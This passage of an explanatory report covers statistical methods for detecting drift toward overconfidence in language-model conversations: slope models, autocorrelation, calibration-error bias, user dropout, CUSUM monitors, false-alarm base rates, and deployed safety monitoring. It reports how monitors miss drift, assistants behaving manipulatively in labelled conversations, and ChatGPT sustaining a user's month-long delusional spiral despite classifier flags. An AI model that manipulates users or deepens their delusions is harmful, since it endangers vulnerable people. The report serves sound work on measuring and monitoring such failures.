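confidence in conversation *i* at turn *t* = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × (t − 1) + error

This is a mixed-effects model, in which *a* is the average starting level, *b* is the average change per turn, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts by which conversation *i* differs from those averages. If the bakery model's confidence went 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95, a line fitted to that conversation alone would start at 0.41 and rise by 0.14 per turn. A conversation that stayed at 0.9 throughout would have a higher start and a slope of zero.

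The spread of the slopes matters as well as their average. An average rise of 0.01 per turn could mean that every conversation rises by 0.01, or that one in ten rises by 0.10 and the rest stay flat. An alarm would be much more useful in the second case.

A positive slope alone doesn't show that the rise was unearned, so the researcher fits the model to tested and reference conversations together and compares their average slopes. Leins's team did this for five kinds of reminder, using conversations without reminders as the reference.

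Starting level and slope are often related. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people using personalised language models over several sessions, participants who felt closer at the start tended to gain less closeness. The published variances imply a correlation of only about −0.19. The link could be stronger for confidence, because confidence cannot rise above 1. Converting confidence to log-odds removes this ceiling, but a move from 0.98 to 0.99 then counts about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.67.

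Some studies give each conversation its own starting level but a common slope, as Aquilina and colleagues did for their simulated users in distress. If conversations drift at different rates, a common slope makes the average trend look more certain than it is. Separate slopes need more data, though, and even with 1,200 conversations, Leins's team got warnings that some of their models were hard to fit. Their main estimates stayed stable when they tried other fitting methods.

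### Why 200 turns are not 200 observations

Each reply builds on the ones before it, so neighbouring turns tend to resemble each other. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested whether 66 properties of the turns in 202 conversations were associated with labels such as manipulative behaviour by the assistant. Treating all 11,639 turns as independent gave 65 significant associations, but 46.2% of these failed a stricter test that resampled whole conversations.

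Schessl resampled the 202 conversations 2,000 times for each association, each time drawing 202 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. If the result often changes sign, it depends on a few conversations.

He also gives a formula for how many independent observations a series of *n* turns is worth:

effective n = n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

The two ρ values are the correlations between neighbouring turns in the two series being compared. With 200 turns and ρ values of 0.8 and 0.33, the effective number of observations is about 116. In a test for drift, the second series is the turn number, whose neighbouring values are almost perfectly correlated. Setting its ρ to 1 and keeping the other at 0.8 reduces the effective number to 200 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 22.

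Pooling turns also gives long conversations too much weight. Schessl's conversations ranged from 5 to 507 turns. One running total had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulation across all turns, but only 0.024 after he removed the differences between conversations. Almost none of the association came from changes within a conversation, which are what a drift study needs to measure.

The stricter test also misses some real effects, so the 46.2% failure rate isn't the rate of false findings. It also may not be typical, because four people supplied all the conversations and one of them contributed 79.1% of the turns. In three public collections of human dialogue, at most 5.3% of the findings failed.

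### Calibration error from a few dozen answers

ECE tends to come out too high in small samples because it ignores the sign of the gap in each bin, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers, ten each at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. By chance, the ten answers at 0.7 will often include six or eight right ones instead of seven. The model's ECE would average about 0.10, even though its true calibration error is zero. With 400 answers, the average would be about 0.03.

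ECE's upward bias in small samples can create the appearance of drift. If 400 conversations reach the first turn and only 40 reach the tenth, ECE would rise from 0.03 to 0.10 with no change in calibration. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, but it also gets noisier as the sample shrinks. Harshavardhan's elaboration test had only fifteen conversations per model, so its ECE figures would be unreliable even with perfect scoring.

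Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found large apparent calibration errors with 200 answers in 15 bins. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models. A test of DeepSeek-8B, a poorly calibrated model, in *The Confidence Trap* (2026) is consistent with this, as its average expected calibration error (ECE) changed little with sample size, from 0.263 with 50 answers to 0.240 with 500. The scores varied five times as much in the small samples, but this overstates the difference because all samples came from the same 771 questions and the large ones overlapped heavily.

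*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a check in which the researcher keeps the model's confidence scores and simulates whether each answer is right, giving an answer at 0.7 a 70% chance of being right. Repeating this 300 times shows how large ECE can get by chance alone. In a drift study, the researcher should run the simulation separately for each turn, using the number of conversations that reached it. For significance tests, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected versions of ECE that subtract the expected chance error, because tests using plain ECE reject well-calibrated models too often.

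### When users who disagree leave

The conversations that reach a late turn may also differ from those that ended earlier. Suppose there are 100 conversations. In 50 of them the user agrees with the model, whose confidence is 0.9 at every turn. In the other 50 the user keeps objecting, and its confidence is 0.6 at every turn. The average at the first turn is 0.75. By the tenth turn, 40 of the objecting users have left, so the average is

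(50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6) / 60 = 0.85

Average confidence has risen by 0.10, but it hasn't changed in any conversation. The same 60 conversations already averaged 0.85 at the first turn, so tracking only those conversations shows no rise. The slope model would also give every conversation a slope of zero.

People seem more likely to leave a conversation when a model argues with them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 participants dropped out of a dialogue meant to debunk a theory, three dropped out of a dialogue on an unrelated subject, and none dropped out of the group that read a list of facts. Those who left had not reported reliably different conspiracy beliefs beforehand, so comparing starting beliefs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, assuming their beliefs hadn't changed, and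 also calculated a worst case by removing the most extreme results from the groups that lost fewer people.

Selection can also hide a trend. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, simulated users often ended unhelpful conversations before the 15-turn limit. One model, Doubao-Pro, still had slightly declining scores as conversations went on. The real decline may have been steeper, since many of the worst conversations had already ended by the later turns.

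Even with separate slopes, the conversations with the most drift will supply the fewest readings if users leave because the model is becoming too sure of itself. Fixed-length scripts avoid this problem but are less realistic.

### Adding up small rises

To catch drift during a conversation, a monitor has to detect many small rises that each look harmless. The *cumulative-sum detector*, or CUSUM, does this by keeping a running total. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for language models and traces CUSUM to work by Page in 1954.

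Let *x* be the excess rise at a turn, meaning the rise in confidence minus the rise in a reference conversation. The detector subtracts a small allowance, here 0.02, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + x − 0.02)

With an alarm level of 0.10, five small rises give the following:

| Turn | Excess rise x | Previous S + x − 0.02 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
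| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth turn, though no single rise exceeds 0.06. The allowance stops tiny rises from adding up, and the floor at zero stops an early fall in confidence from cancelling a later rise.

The detector is still sensitive to bad readings. If one reading is 0.06 too low and the next is 0.06 too high, *x* is 0.12 and S jumps to 0.10. Averaging several readings at each turn makes this less likely. A higher alarm level also helps, but it delays detection, so detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes such a comparison within single replies. A trained CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect that a model had begun to make something up, compared with 31 for a simpler detector, counting only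 the cases each one detected.

### How much one conversation can reveal

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations. The user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked one question per turn. A program calculated the correct answers. All three models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns but only about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, their accuracy on those later turns stayed at 65% to 71%.

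A detector needs a baseline of normal behaviour to detect a change, but here the decline began at the first turn. In most configurations, no setting of the accuracy detectors could keep false alarms at 5%, because the conversations used as the baseline were also collapsing. A drift monitor that uses the first ten turns as its baseline would have the same problem if the model drifted during them.

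The measures that need no answer key were also misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, its repeated replies to the same question became more alike in wording. Their final answers agreed less often, but the rate fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. If we treat this agreement rate as a rough measure of confidence, confidence fell while the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) grew from 0.18 to 0.56. A detector triggered only by rising confidence would have missed this severe overconfidence.

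Şenol also tested the detectors on conversations with the correct summary, where accuracy changed only when the questions did. The planned CUSUM detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. It missed so many partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A version designed afterwards detected 14 of 18 for Llama, but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no change. It required knowing which answers were right, information a deployed monitor doesn't have.

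Part of the difficulty is simply that right-or-wrong results are noisy. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a threshold on the average of recent results can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁ × σ₀ + z₂ × σ₁) / √(mW)

Here *m* is the number of conversations and *W* is the number of recent turns averaged in each. The σ values are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the drop, and the z values depend on the error rates the researcher will accept. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and each average covers 20 turns, then with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for eighteen. Repeated checking makes drops harder to detect. With 67 checks and the overall false-alarm rate held at 5%, the smallest detectable drop for one conversation rises to 0.38.

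Confidence readings can be much less noisy than right-or-wrong results. With a random error of 0.05 per reading, the same formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 0.03 when one conversation is tested once. The formula assumes independent errors, so the real figure would be higher. If readings are steady, a change may therefore be detectable in one conversation, but checking whether it was justified still takes many conversations with known answers.

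Showing that false alarms are rare also takes more data than most studies have. If a detector raises no alarms in *n* conversations without drift, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 22% for 12 conversations, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations drift, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations,

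- 100 drift, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 9,900 don't drift, and it flags 495 of them

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

If a second check of the flagged conversations has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 real cases and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are right. Two model judges that are both biased toward confident prose would do worse.

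How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm adds only a few seconds if the software just prompts the model to reread the user's facts and list the explanations still open, but 495 false alarms are a serious burden if a person has to read each conversation.

A correction as simple as a reminder may not need an alarm. In the ADHD experiment, Leins's team sent reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the monitor found that the model had moved too far from its starting behaviour. Both slowed the drift, by 22% to 38% depending on the reminder, and the alarm-triggered ones had no clear advantage. An alarm responds only after drift has happened, and this one went off so often that it didn't reduce the number of reminders. But when a monitor used the ratings to write instructions about the specific behaviours that had changed, drift slowed by 87%. For the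 bakery, this suggests a message saying that the model has stopped considering the roadworks, instead of a general reminder to stay open-minded.

### Scores for whole conversations

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score to measure how far a conversation has moved from what the user wanted. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and time. The paper reports that it has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift earlier than standard measures of text overlap.

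The score would probably miss the drift in the bakery conversation, because the model did what the owner asked each time while its confidence rose. The score is also *prefix-monotone*, which means it moves in only one direction as the conversation gets longer. If it can only rise, it can't show that a model has reopened a question it had closed. Any score that only rises will correlate with human ratings that tend to rise over a conversation, so its correlation should be compared with that of the turn number alone.

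*Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, a preprint by Pendyala, makes the bolder claim that risky phases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations last several turns and predict later failures. It classifies each turn as low, medium or high risk. In the main test, a failure within three turns was 2.33 times as likely after a high-risk turn as after a low-risk one. In conversations held out for later checks, the statistically significant ratios were lower, between 1.19 and 1.70.

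Some of the persistence comes from the method. Pendyala calculates each turn's risk from averages over roughly the last three and ten turns, so neighbouring turns share most of their data and would have similar risk values even if the underlying quality were random. Pendyala compares the length of phases with 1.5 turns, the average expected if turns are independent and all three states are equally common. But a state that covers 70% of turns would last 3.3 turns on average by chance.

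The predictions reach up to 20 turns ahead, but the conversations average only six to eight turns, so most end long before that. A Gemini model labelled failures in 41% to 49% of turns, far more than the 1% in the base-rate example. People who checked random samples agreed with 96% of its labels. One of the warning signals still predicted failure after an adjustment for turns from the same conversation. The study offers some evidence that poor replies cluster, but it doesn't show that a monitor could predict rising overconfidence.

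### Monitoring in deployed products

Developers have published more about users in danger than about models that become overconfident. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to detect risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI also stores short safety notes that can carry relevant facts between conversations, which matters because delusional spirals often continue across many chats.

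In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also gives no rates of missed cases or false alarms. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, but this doesn't measure how often the system raised false alarms. OpenAI's earlier post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also reports a relative change, a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards.

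In outside tests, ChatGPT sent parents few alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts overall and notes that OpenAI disputes the findings. This isn't a miss rate, because not every prompt necessarily called for an alert. But explicit statements about suicide should be much easier to detect than a gradual rise in a model's certainty.

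Detection also achieves little if nobody responds. Adler found that OpenAI's own classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, yet his spiral lasted nearly a month. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read. No developer seems to have published how often a live monitor catches drift toward overconfidence or premature closure, or how often it raises a false alarm.
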